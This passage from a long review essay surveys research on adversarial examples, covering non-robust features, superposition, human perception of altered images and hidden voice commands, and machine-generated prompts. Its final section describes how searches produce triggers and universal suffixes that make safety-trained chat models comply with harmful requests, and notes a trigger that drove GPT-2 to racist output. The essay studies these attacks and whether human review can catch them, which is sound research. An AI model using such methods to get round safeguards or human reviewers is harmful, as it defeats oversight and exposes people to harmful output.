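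Nakkiran also pointed out that if a classifier can learn correct labels from mislabelled training pictures, it can learn wrong ones from correctly labelled pictures with faint changes. By the 2019 figures, an attacker who could alter every CIFAR-10 training picture this way would make the trained classifier give the neighbouring label 43.7% of the time, and someone checking the training labels would find nothing wrong.

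### Leaks, distillation and a loose definition

A small change can also strengthen an ordinary feature, for instance by making a dog slightly more frog-like in a way people would recognise if it were stronger. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked how much of the 2019 result such changes explain. When labels are random, the robust features in the original pictures are unrelated to the assigned label, so a learner can pick up even a slight change if it is consistent.

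To measure the effect, Goh took ten simple features from a robust linear classifier, trained a new linear classifier on these alone, and tested it on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. It scored 23.5% when trained on the set with random labels, well above the 10% expected from guessing, and more complex robust features might raise that score further. Goh compares this score with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the restricted ImageNet result, and the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. When trained on the set with moved labels, the classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh found no leak in that set and accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the result from it.

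Engstrom and colleagues said they had built the second set for this reason. In that set, the robust features strongly indicate the wrong class, and a small change cannot reverse that. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for premise 1 than the higher 63.3%. The leak also matters for premise 2, because a leaked trace is part of a feature people recognise, and they miss it only because it is faint.

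Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the new classifier was merely learning the first one's behaviour from its mistakes, which is called distillation. In one of Wallace's experiments, a classifier learned to read handwritten digits from mislabelled pictures of clothing. The reply was that this is the same hypothesis in other words. The new networks often had a different design from the first, so they could not have copied its internal settings. They could have copied its features, but that would help on clean pictures only if the features were good.

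Goh and Nakkiran also criticised the definition of a non-robust feature. One can start with a feature that tracks something plain, such as how blue the sky is, and add a huge multiple of a pixel pattern that hardly ever varies in ordinary photographs. The sum still tracks blueness in ordinary photographs, so it counts as useful. It also counts as non-robust, because an attacker can reverse the feature by adding a trace of the rare pattern. Yet all of its information comes from blueness, which people can see, and none from the pattern the attacker controls. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because one can build such a feature from any robust one.

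Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formulas allow this, but argue that their experiment rules it out. If attacks worked only through combinations like this one, the altered, relabeled pictures would contain a meaningless pattern that pointed to the new label and visible features that pointed to the old class. A classifier trained on them would fail on clean pictures, but theirs did not.

### Artefacts

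Even if a fragile feature predicts the label, it may not be a property of the thing in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) proposes that some of these features are artefacts, by-products of how a system processes its input. One of his examples is a lens flare, which reveals where the light in a photograph came from but was not present in the scene. He also describes a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer across the visual field. The aura perfectly predicted that stretch of forest even though it was not part of the forest.

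Buckner does not conclude that every feature people can't see is an artefact. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks drab to us may be vivid to them. The colour difference is real even though most people will never see it.

To tell the two cases apart, Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether a feature appears under very different methods, and testing whether acting on it changes anything else. For example, migraine medicine would remove the aura without changing the forest.

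Artefacts would satisfy premise 1 in a limited sense, since they carry information and the model has learned to use them. They would make premise 2 less alarming, because people might learn to recognise a network's artefacts once someone had worked out their causes, just as photographers recognise a lens flare because they know how lenses produce it. People would still need an instrument to detect a feature like the birds' extra colour.

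### Other training methods

Li and colleagues ran something close to Buckner's second test. The classifiers in the 2019 experiments all learned from labelled pictures, so they trained networks in three ways that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise. Li and colleagues then added a simple classifier on top of each trained network to test how well it could sort pictures.

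They trained each network on the original pictures, a robustified set and a non-robust set, then divided its accuracy after training on each filtered set by its accuracy after training on the originals. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept 79% of its normal accuracy with robust features and 31% with non-robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, where contrastive learning kept 78% with robust features and 7% with non-robust ones, although learning from labels still kept 65% with the non-robust set. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways.

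Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. The features failed to carry over to other methods even when they were extracted from networks trained without labels, so the failure isn't only because a signal that just predicts labels is of little use to a network that never sees them.

This result doesn't refute Premise 1, because an attack only needs the target to have learned the feature, whether or not a differently trained model would have. But it does undermine the idea that these models have picked up a fact about dogs that humans can't see. If they had, that fact should also have been useful to a network trained to fill in missing patches of dog images.

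### Features packed too tightly

A more recent explanation attributes the weakness to how networks store information. A layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space those numbers define. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold thousands of concepts if their directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. This works because any one input involves few of those concepts.

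The price is interference between concepts. If *a*ᵢ is how strongly concept *i* is present and *v*ᵢ is its direction, with length 1, then the network's reading for concept *j* is

*a*ⱼ + the sum over all other concepts *i* of *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ)

The product *v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ is the overlap, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Suppose "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 other concepts. If an attacker strengthens each of these by 0.05, the reading for "dog" rises by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as though a dog had appeared. Many negligible contributions add up, as they did with the 10,000 numbers. But each of those numbers was slightly informative about the label, while the 400 concepts need not be related to dogs.

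Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it to see the effect. A strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as a clean image did. Software could look for this kind of sign even when a person sees nothing unusual.

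Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the best possible attack. A small network had to pass its input through a layer, whose width they varied, and then report which of several classes had the most evidence. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial example when the layer had as many numbers as there were classes. Attacks succeeded when the layer was narrower, and they closely matched the calculated ones. The researchers also varied how the classes occurred together in the training data. If the classes were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged the directions representing them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. The rate rose to 98% when strong patterns in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

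So shared fragile features aren't needed to explain transfer, at least in this toy setting. It is less clear whether interference matters as much in realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues predicted, from the overlaps alone, how an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects when they forced the ten classes through a layer of two numbers, but that classifier was only 59% accurate on clean images. With a layer of ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and say that other causes may matter more elsewhere.

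The theory also has to explain why classifiers can learn from pictures that look mislabelled. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain jumbled combinations of useful features, so a classifier trained on them learns some of those features, but neither team tested this.

If superposition is the main cause, premise 1 is half right. The model learns the features, but the overlaps that an attack exploits are a side effect of storing so many of them. The pattern a reviewer would look for in the altered pixels need not mean "dog" to anyone, because it consists of faint traces of unrelated things. When Stevinson and colleagues made a classifier mistake a truck for a car, the attack also weakened the evidence for "horse" and strengthened the evidence for "ship".

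### The evidence in 2026

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, extended the basic finding beyond everyday photographs by repeating the mislabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. On microscope slides of tissue, a classifier trained only on altered images with wrong labels scored 59% on clean ones, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it scored 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers assigned the wrong labels at random, and Goh had found that robust features can leak into that version of the experiment, so they may account for some of the accuracy.

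Mouton and colleagues also measured how fragile features affect a classifier's accuracy. On the tissue slides, an ordinary classifier was right 89% of the time, and an adversarially trained one, which relies mainly on robust features, was right 76% of the time. When the images were blurred, made noisy or damaged in similar ways, accuracy fell to 25% for the ordinary classifier and 46% for the adversarially trained one. Fragile features improve accuracy when new images resemble the training images, but on most of the collections they reduce it when the images change. These results are consistent with fragile features being either a real but delicate signal or a by-product of how the scans were made and processed.

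Crawford and colleagues tried to sort attacks into those that use features and those that are bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starts and measured how far an altered picture moved the copies' average answer. They then divided that shift by the typical difference in the average answer between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack shifts the copies' answer about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it affects only the classifier it targeted.

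| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack (%) | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

These figures are for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between features and bugs rather than two separate groups. With a cut-off of 0.01, the share for the smallest changes drops to 23%, but under either cut-off bugs become rare as the changes grow.

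Other tests support the distinction between features and bugs. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiments with standard attacks, the new classifiers scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with moved ones, not far from the 2019 results. With attacks built to be bugs, following Nakkiran's method, they scored 11.3% and 7.8%. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, standard attacks still produced the attacker's label 95% of the time, while 86% of the bug pictures were classified correctly again. Bugs also became rarer under a training method that favours network settings where small changes make little difference, but attackers could manipulate features as easily as before.

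The score treats anything that affects the copies as a feature of the data, but according to Stevinson and colleagues, copies can share a vulnerability simply because their concepts are arranged in the same way. The mislabelling results make it likely that high-scoring attacks contain something useful on average, but they don't show this for any particular picture.

The table poses a problem for the argument that human review must fail, because premises 1 and 2 are best supported at different sizes of change. People are least likely to notice the smallest changes, but those attacks most often turn out to be bugs, which count against premise 1. Premise 1 has the most support at 8/255, but a careful viewer may be able to see a change of that size, which makes premise 2 less certain. Experiments are needed to determine how much people see at each size.

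All of these experiments altered each picture separately, while premise 1 is about universal attacks. The closest evidence in this debate is a 2018 study by Jetley, Lord and Torr that Ilyas and colleagues cite. It identified patterns that look meaningless to people and cause errors when added to pictures, yet classifiers need these same patterns for their normal accuracy. Premise 1 predicts this for images, but researchers studying meaningless suffixes have had to look for separate evidence inside language models.

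## What people see and hear in adversarial images and sounds

The classifier experiments behind premise 1 had no human subjects. Since 2018, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have tested people on adversarial images and sounds, and their results look contradictory. One team concluded that people can decipher adversarial images, but another reanalysed the same data and found little agreement between people and machines. Much of the conflict arises because the studies set different tasks. People may lean slightly towards the machine's wrong answer without noticing that a picture has changed, or they may see the change clearly but be unable to predict how the machine will classify it.

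### Spotting an altered picture

Pixel values in an ordinary digital picture run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 levels.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a method of altering portraits so that image generators can't learn a person's face from them. The researchers showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of portraits side by side and asked which portrait in each pair had been altered, with "both are the same" as a third option. At a limit of 4 levels, the volunteers did no better than chance. At 8 levels, they found the altered portrait 60.8% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

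Another study came closer to ordinary review by not showing people the original for comparison. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants saw 50 pictures one at a time and labelled each one clean or altered. Half had been altered to mislead models that handle both images and text. Participants flagged 42% of the altered pictures when pixels changed by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when they changed by up to 8. These rates are hard to interpret without the share of clean pictures flagged by mistake. In the 8-level test, people also did worse on the clean pictures, which suggests that many answers were guesses.

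The same researchers compared four attack methods, each limited to changing a pixel by at most 16 levels. Ten people each looked at 40 pictures, ten from each method, and had to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so attacks with the same limit per pixel can differ greatly in how visible they are. The rates don't measure what share of altered pictures a reviewer would catch, because all 40 pictures were altered and each person had to pick half of them.

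### Brief glimpses

Whether people can see a change to an image doesn't settle whether it pushes them towards the wrong answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested for this influence by giving people very little time to look. Each of 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen, where a picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

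The researchers altered the pictures by 32 levels, which is enough to see, but someone with unlimited time would generally still recognize the cat. To make the changes more likely to fool people too, they searched for ones that fooled ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra first layer that imitates the blurring in human peripheral vision.

People might make more mistakes on altered pictures simply because noise makes a briefly seen picture harder to recognise. To control for this, the researchers also turned each pattern of changes upside down and added it to the same picture. A flipped pattern is as strong and coarse as the original but no longer lines up with the picture. For example, a dark streak that ran along the edge of a cat's ear might now fall across its paws. The flipped patterns changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright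 ones succeeded 57 to 89% of the time. If people also do worse with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, the explanation must involve how the pattern fits the picture, because the amount of noise is the same.

People were somewhat less accurate with upright patterns than with flipped ones. This was true for 22 of 35 people on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that includes the same experiment, reports an average gap of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

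In another condition, neither button was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three groups, so the pattern did more than make the picture harder to recognise. This bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

Wichmann and Geirhos complain that others often cite this study as proof that people suffer from adversarial examples. They point out that people were only about 75% correct to begin with, where guessing gives 50%, and that the two classes in each pair were closely related. Changes of 32 levels may also hide useful parts of a picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time for the cat and dog task, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright patterns and 8.9% with flipped ones. They accept that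 some of the original effect may have come from the changes hiding parts of the picture.

### Small changes and unlimited time

The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of only 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. The content of a photograph would normally overwhelm such a faint signal, so the researchers showed two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Since both versions had the same content, only the faint changes could make one look more like a cat than the other.

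They ran three main versions of the test, with nearly 400 people in each.

In one comparison, both pictures were copies of the same photograph of the thing people were asked about, such as a cat. The researchers altered one copy to seem more cat-like to neural networks and the other to seem less so. People chose the more cat-like copy 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Sharpening or blurring the cat might be enough to cause this.

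The next version used photographs of things other than cats. One copy of each photograph had a pattern that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had the same pattern mirrored left to right. Mirroring is a stricter control than turning the pattern upside down, since the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. People showed a bias of 5 to 7 points towards the copies with the unmirrored pattern. They also found those copies more distorted, although a further experiment indicated that they did not base their choices on distortion.

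In the last version, one copy had a pattern for "cat" and the other a pattern for "truck". The same pair appeared with both questions, and people's choices shifted with the question, again by 5 to 7 points. Someone who merely preferred the more distorted picture would have chosen the same one each time. But the questions were odd, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

At 2 levels, people in this last test chose the picture that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the attack chose it on 85.3%. If a chooser either detects the difference or guesses with even odds, people detected it on 4% of trials and the network on 71%. The effect on people grew with the size of the change, but even at 16 levels they rarely misnamed an altered picture shown on its own.

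In a separate experiment, 396 people judged patterns from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, to be more like the target than patterns from convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches. The difference was 10 to 13 points. The self-attention patterns followed the edges of objects more closely, though edge strength only weakly predicted which picture people chose.

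The volunteers in the portrait study couldn't spot changes of 4 levels, so some people swayed by changes of 2 levels were probably reacting to something they could not have pointed out. This is an inference, because the two studies used different pictures and attacks.

If this is right, a reviewer's judgement can be biased without the reviewer knowing. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that someone could use such changes to shift opinion across a large population, perhaps by making a politician look more trustworthy. They tested only categories such as cats and bottles, and nobody knows whether the effect extends to trust. A shift of two points would hardly matter to a moderator deciding whether to remove one picture. It could matter more when a developer collects thousands of comparisons between nearly identical pictures and trains a model on them, since that task closely resembles the experiment.

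### Guessing what the machine sees

People might also work out a machine's mistake by reasoning about it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that AlexNet had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. Others looked like coloured television static, or were altered versions of digits, photographs and computer-drawn objects. The researchers recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments and reported the share who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

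In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average. The table gives both measures.

| Pictures and task | Options | Agreement expected by chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | People above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 2 | 50 | 74.2 | 98 |
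| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 2 | 50 | 61.6 | 91 |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label | 48 | 2.1 | 10.1 | 88 |
| Patterns: "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 90 |
| Static: match a picture to a label | 8 | 12.5 | 29.0 | 81 |
| Altered digits | 9 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 89 |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 50 | 73.5 | 87 |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 50 | 59.6 | 83 |

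The two rows with 48 options show how nearly everyone can be above chance while hardly anyone agrees with the machine. Each person labelled 48 pictures. A guesser would match the machine once on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as above chance, and so did half of those with exactly one. The probability that a guesser gets *k* matches is

P(*k*) = C(48, *k*) · (1/48)^*k* · (47/48)^(48 − *k*)

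where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of 48. This gives a 37% chance of exactly one match and a 26% chance of two or more. By this scoring, 45% of a group of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the machine.

The real participants matched the machine on almost five pictures out of 48, about five times the number expected from guessing. Still, none of the 335 people in the two experiments agreed with it on as many as half the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the original measure fairly tests whether agreement exceeds chance, but they object to using it to measure how much agreement there is.

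A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled a chain-link fence did look like one. For at least three-quarters of the patterns, people's most common answer differed from the machine's. Even so, the machine's label was among people's five most common answers for 63% of the patterns in the guessing task, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the patterns evidently gave people some clue.

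Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out implausible labels. To test this, they offered four labels for each of ten patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people saw wrong labels that also suited the picture. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This second group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had been more than 99% confident in its answer with 1,000 labels to choose from.

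The choice of picture mattered as much as the choice of labels. Agreement was well above chance for pictures that other people had picked as the best examples of their category and below chance for the worst examples, although the network was equally confident about both. When the team used a standard attack to make static-like pictures, agreement was at chance, and no single picture did better.

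The last of these experiments is the most relevant to premise 1, which relies partly on attacks transferring between models. The researchers chose 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People again did better than chance when the wrong labels were random, but slightly worse than chance when the wrong labels were suitable ones. An attack can therefore transfer between networks without becoming readable to people.

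Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people tend to see a resemblance to the target when the noise is visible, the attack transfers well and the machine recognises ordinary pictures as well as people do. The results with random labels fit a weak form of this conjecture, in which people see some resemblance. But a reviewer would need to know which resemblance the machine acts on. Zhou and Firestone compare the pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one, a distinction that people can make but a classifier cannot express, because it has to choose one of its labels.

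Training might help, since people improved during the static experiment. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so people may also have been ruling out pictures they had already used. A reviewer would do best when there are few possible targets, as with the number on a speed-limit sign.

### Robust networks and images that divide models

Adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile features, so an attack on it has to change more robust ones. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained and standard networks to alter pictures towards a chosen category, then asked people what they saw. Changes from the adversarially trained networks strongly shifted people's answers towards that category, and could make a picture resemble two categories at once. Changes from the standard networks did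 not shift answers towards the chosen category.

That last result seems to conflict with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. They attacked six networks together, made the changes survive rotation and rescaling, and let people compare two versions side by side. A bias of a few points could appear under those conditions but not in a less sensitive test.

Models of the brain give indirect support for the difference between standard and robust networks. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used scans of four people to build network models that predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. In models built on standard networks, image changes too small for people to see caused very large shifts in the predicted activity, but these changes often failed to transfer to other models. Changes from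 robust networks transferred better and looked meaningful. The researchers did not test whether any of these changes affect a living brain or what a person reports seeing.

Robust networks could still categorise images differently from people. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed testing this with images that two models confidently classify in different ways. A person can agree with at most one of the models, so every response counts against at least one of them, even if nobody knows the right answer. When the researchers compared robust models with standard ones, people tended to agree with the robust model. When they compared two robust models, the images were often unrecognisable.

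Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, solved that problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator could produce. Using four robust classifiers and eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship, they made 1,008 images that pairs of classifiers labelled differently. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' labels, with ten people judging each image.

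On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of nine people who saw an image predicted the tenth person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers matched that answer only about 50% of the time.

The test's design partly explains these figures. On every image, two of the four classifiers gave opposite answers, and every human answer matched exactly one of the two, so the four scores had to average 50%. The test could still have identified a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do. Such a classifier scored at least 85.5% in a simulation, but none of the four real classifiers stood out.

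The general gap between classifiers and people is better measured with classifiers that weren't used to make the images. The same four agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time on images made to divide other pairs. Another 17 robust classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. All of them were trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels to ordinary photographs, which does little to constrain how they classify pictures unlike any photograph.

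Adversarial training helps reviewers by forcing attackers to make changes that people are more likely to see. But a reviewer who sees a lion in an unusual picture still can't assume that the model will classify it as one, particularly if the attacker designed the picture to target that model.

### Hidden speech

The voice commands that people hear as noise are made by stripping a recording of everything the speech recogniser doesn't use. In the original test, listeners wrote down what they heard, and nobody could recover the commands. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, thought this test was too hard. People often know more than they can report, and a choice between two answers can reveal partial knowledge.

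The researchers recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and excluded about a quarter for failing attention or sound checks. Guessing would score 50% in all five.

| Task | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6 |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2 |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6 |
| Choose the missing word from options that appear only after the clip | 67.8 |
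| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6 |

The arithmetic problems are the strongest evidence that people understood whole messages, because mishearing one number usually leads to the wrong answer. A listener who caught only the word "minus" could still do fairly well by choosing the smaller option, but people got 67.8% right on the problems where that strategy gives the wrong answer.

If, as before, people either know the answer or guess evenly, 64.6% correct means that they knew it on about 29% of trials. This is well above zero but far less than the recogniser understood. The phrases with missing words were also the 20 that earlier listeners had most easily recognised as speech, and everyone knew that the clips might contain English, which someone hearing a burst of noise from a video in the next room would not.

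Most listeners don't need to understand a command to protect themselves. Lepori and Firestone point out that people may realise someone is attacking their phone without knowing what the attacker wants. In the test with single clips, listeners correctly identified 63% of the hidden speech but also mistook 38.5% of the backwards clips for speech. This test probably understates their ability to notice an attack, because backwards clips are an unusually hard comparison and a garbled command would stand out more among ordinary music and conversation.

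Other attacks on speech systems are harder to detect by ear. Some use ultrasonic frequencies, which people cannot hear, although a microphone that filters out those frequencies would block the attack. Others use the slightly altered recordings described earlier, although the attack's inventors say that people can hear the difference if they listen closely.

### The crocodile conjecture and premise 2

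Wichmann and Geirhos named their "crocodile conjecture" after the photograph of bananas that a classifier took for a crocodile. They define a proper adversarial example for people as strictly as researchers define one for machines: a tiny change to any picture must be able to produce any wrong label chosen in advance. Their test would change no pixel value in the banana photograph by more than 1% of its range. People would look directly at the altered photograph for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and have to choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Wichmann and Geirhos would accept that they were wrong if people chose "crocodile". They think this is impossible because people recognise objects largely by shape, and such small changes can't alter an outline.

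The smallest changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, 2 levels out of 255 or about 0.8%, fall within this limit. The results do not refute the conjecture, because people who say that one omelette looks slightly more like a cat than another still know that both are omelettes.

The conjecture is also hard to test fairly. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, but nobody can do this with a person, whose answers vary from one moment to the next and depend on what came before. Researchers therefore have to test people with attacks made for networks. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person may have weaknesses of their own that remain hidden for this reason. The comparison between 52% and 85.3% is fairer than most because the network was also tested with an attack made for other networks. It was still far more susceptible than people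 were.

Taken literally, premise 2 is false for images. People can perceive some of the features that attacks use, in the sense that the features influence their choices, even at 2 levels. But this influence is too weak to help a reviewer. If each person had an independent 52% chance of choosing correctly, a majority vote would need about 1,700 people to be right 95% of the time. They would also need two versions of the picture to compare and an instruction to look for a cat.

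Reviewers need to notice that something is wrong or to work out what the model will do, and the premise is often true for both tasks. In the portrait study, people could not detect changes of 4 levels even with the original beside them. Crawford and colleagues' results at 3 and 5 levels suggest that most successful attacks of about that size use shared features. Premises 1 and 2 can therefore both hold for image attacks within a narrow range of sizes. It is uncertain where that range lies, because Crawford and colleagues used tiny photographs of animals and vehicles while the volunteers saw portraits, and because attacks of equal size can differ so much in visibility.

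## What readers can make of machine-generated prompts

The image and sound experiments mostly tested changes that people could barely detect. Changes to text affect whole tokens and are usually visible, so premise 2 depends on what readers understand, except for tricks such as white type and look-alike letters. Researchers have studied whether people can find the important words in a garbled prompt and whether they notice tampering, but have rarely studied whether people can predict what the model will do.

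### From triggers to suffixes

The searches that produce triggers and suffixes repeatedly estimate which replacement tokens would make the desired output more likely, try some of them and keep the best. This procedure doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the result is often gibberish.

Some machine-generated prompts are readable, though. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* attacked three models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence did follow. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction. The researchers then took other strongly associated words from the data, and found that "tv" cut one model's accuracy to 1.5%, even though it does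 not change the meaning of the sentence it precedes, as "nobody" arguably does.

These triggers strongly support premise 1, because the attack exploited a feature the models had learned that predicted the label in ordinary data. They count against premise 2, because anyone can read "tv" and someone who had studied the training data could have predicted its effect.

Other triggers in the same study were harder to explain. Those for "why" questions contained "because", which often precedes the answer. But triggers built only from words with strong associations of this kind worked barely better than inserting the attacker's answer alone. The trigger for GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, was a nonsensical string that led the model to produce explicitly racist text in 63% of samples. The string included the name of a racial group, but that word alone had this effect in only 2% of samples.

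*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) applied this kind of search to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The aim was to find a single suffix that would make a model comply with whatever request came before it. The suffixes found this way also worked to some extent on models whose internals the researchers could not inspect. Much of the later research on whether people can understand such strings uses the same search with harmless targets.

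### A garbled prompt about stars

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) began with ordinary instructions such as "Describe the star formation process." They had a model write 100 answers to each instruction, then searched for a different prompt that would make those answers as likely as possible. For the instruction about stars, the search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

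To measure how well a new prompt *q* imitates the original *p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = E[log P(*a* | *p*) − log P(*a* | *q*)]

Here *a* is an answer the model gives to *p*, P(*a* | *q*) is the probability that it would give the same answer to *q*, and E is the average over answers. The result is zero if the two prompts produce exactly the same distribution of answers, and it grows as the distributions diverge.

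The garbled prompt scored 4.4. When the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt, its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that a typical answer to the original instruction is about 80 times less likely after the garbled prompt than after the instruction itself, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. These ratios are less dramatic than they seem, because small differences at each token multiply over a long answer.

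This garbled prompt, which people often cite as working better than plain English, imitated the original instruction better than one particular paraphrase did. It can't beat the original, which scores zero by definition. The paraphrase also changed the task slightly, from giving a description to explaining causes. In another example, the original instruction was to give two ways to aerate soil. GPT-4's version left out the number, but the garbled one contained "ways" and "két", Hungarian for "two".

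Several of the strange tokens are foreign words. An instruction to give an opinion on problems that could arise from using AI became a string that includes "problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI". "Которы" is most of the Russian word for "which", and "vil" is Danish for "will". Someone who knew a little of both languages could work out the gist. Melamed and colleagues mention a similar case in which the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made an image generator draw birds. Raphaël Millière pointed out that the phrase resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

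Some of the readable words may be left over from the text that the search started with. When Melamed and colleagues started from GPT-4's guess, the garbled result imitated the original better than the guess did in 92% of 100 cases, compared with only 54% when they started from arbitrary tokens. Limiting the search to tokens found in English text removed many of the odd characters without significantly changing how well the prompts worked. Adding a penalty for unnatural wording made the prompts more fluent but worse at imitating the originals.

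The prompts also transferred to other models. The researchers tested 100 garbled prompts found using Vicuna, an open chat model, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Gemini Pro faithfully answered the original instruction in 75 cases, GPT-4 in 62 and Claude 3 Haiku in 36. For images, transfer suggested that models share features people do not use. For these prompts, a simpler explanation is possible, since any model that knows the word "stars" can pick it out of the string, just as a person can.

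### Keywords, fillers and the last word

Many of the odd tokens in garbled prompts seem to affect the model's output, not just the few readable words. Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a marker meaning "unknown", and this generally changed the output more for garbled prompts than for plain ones.

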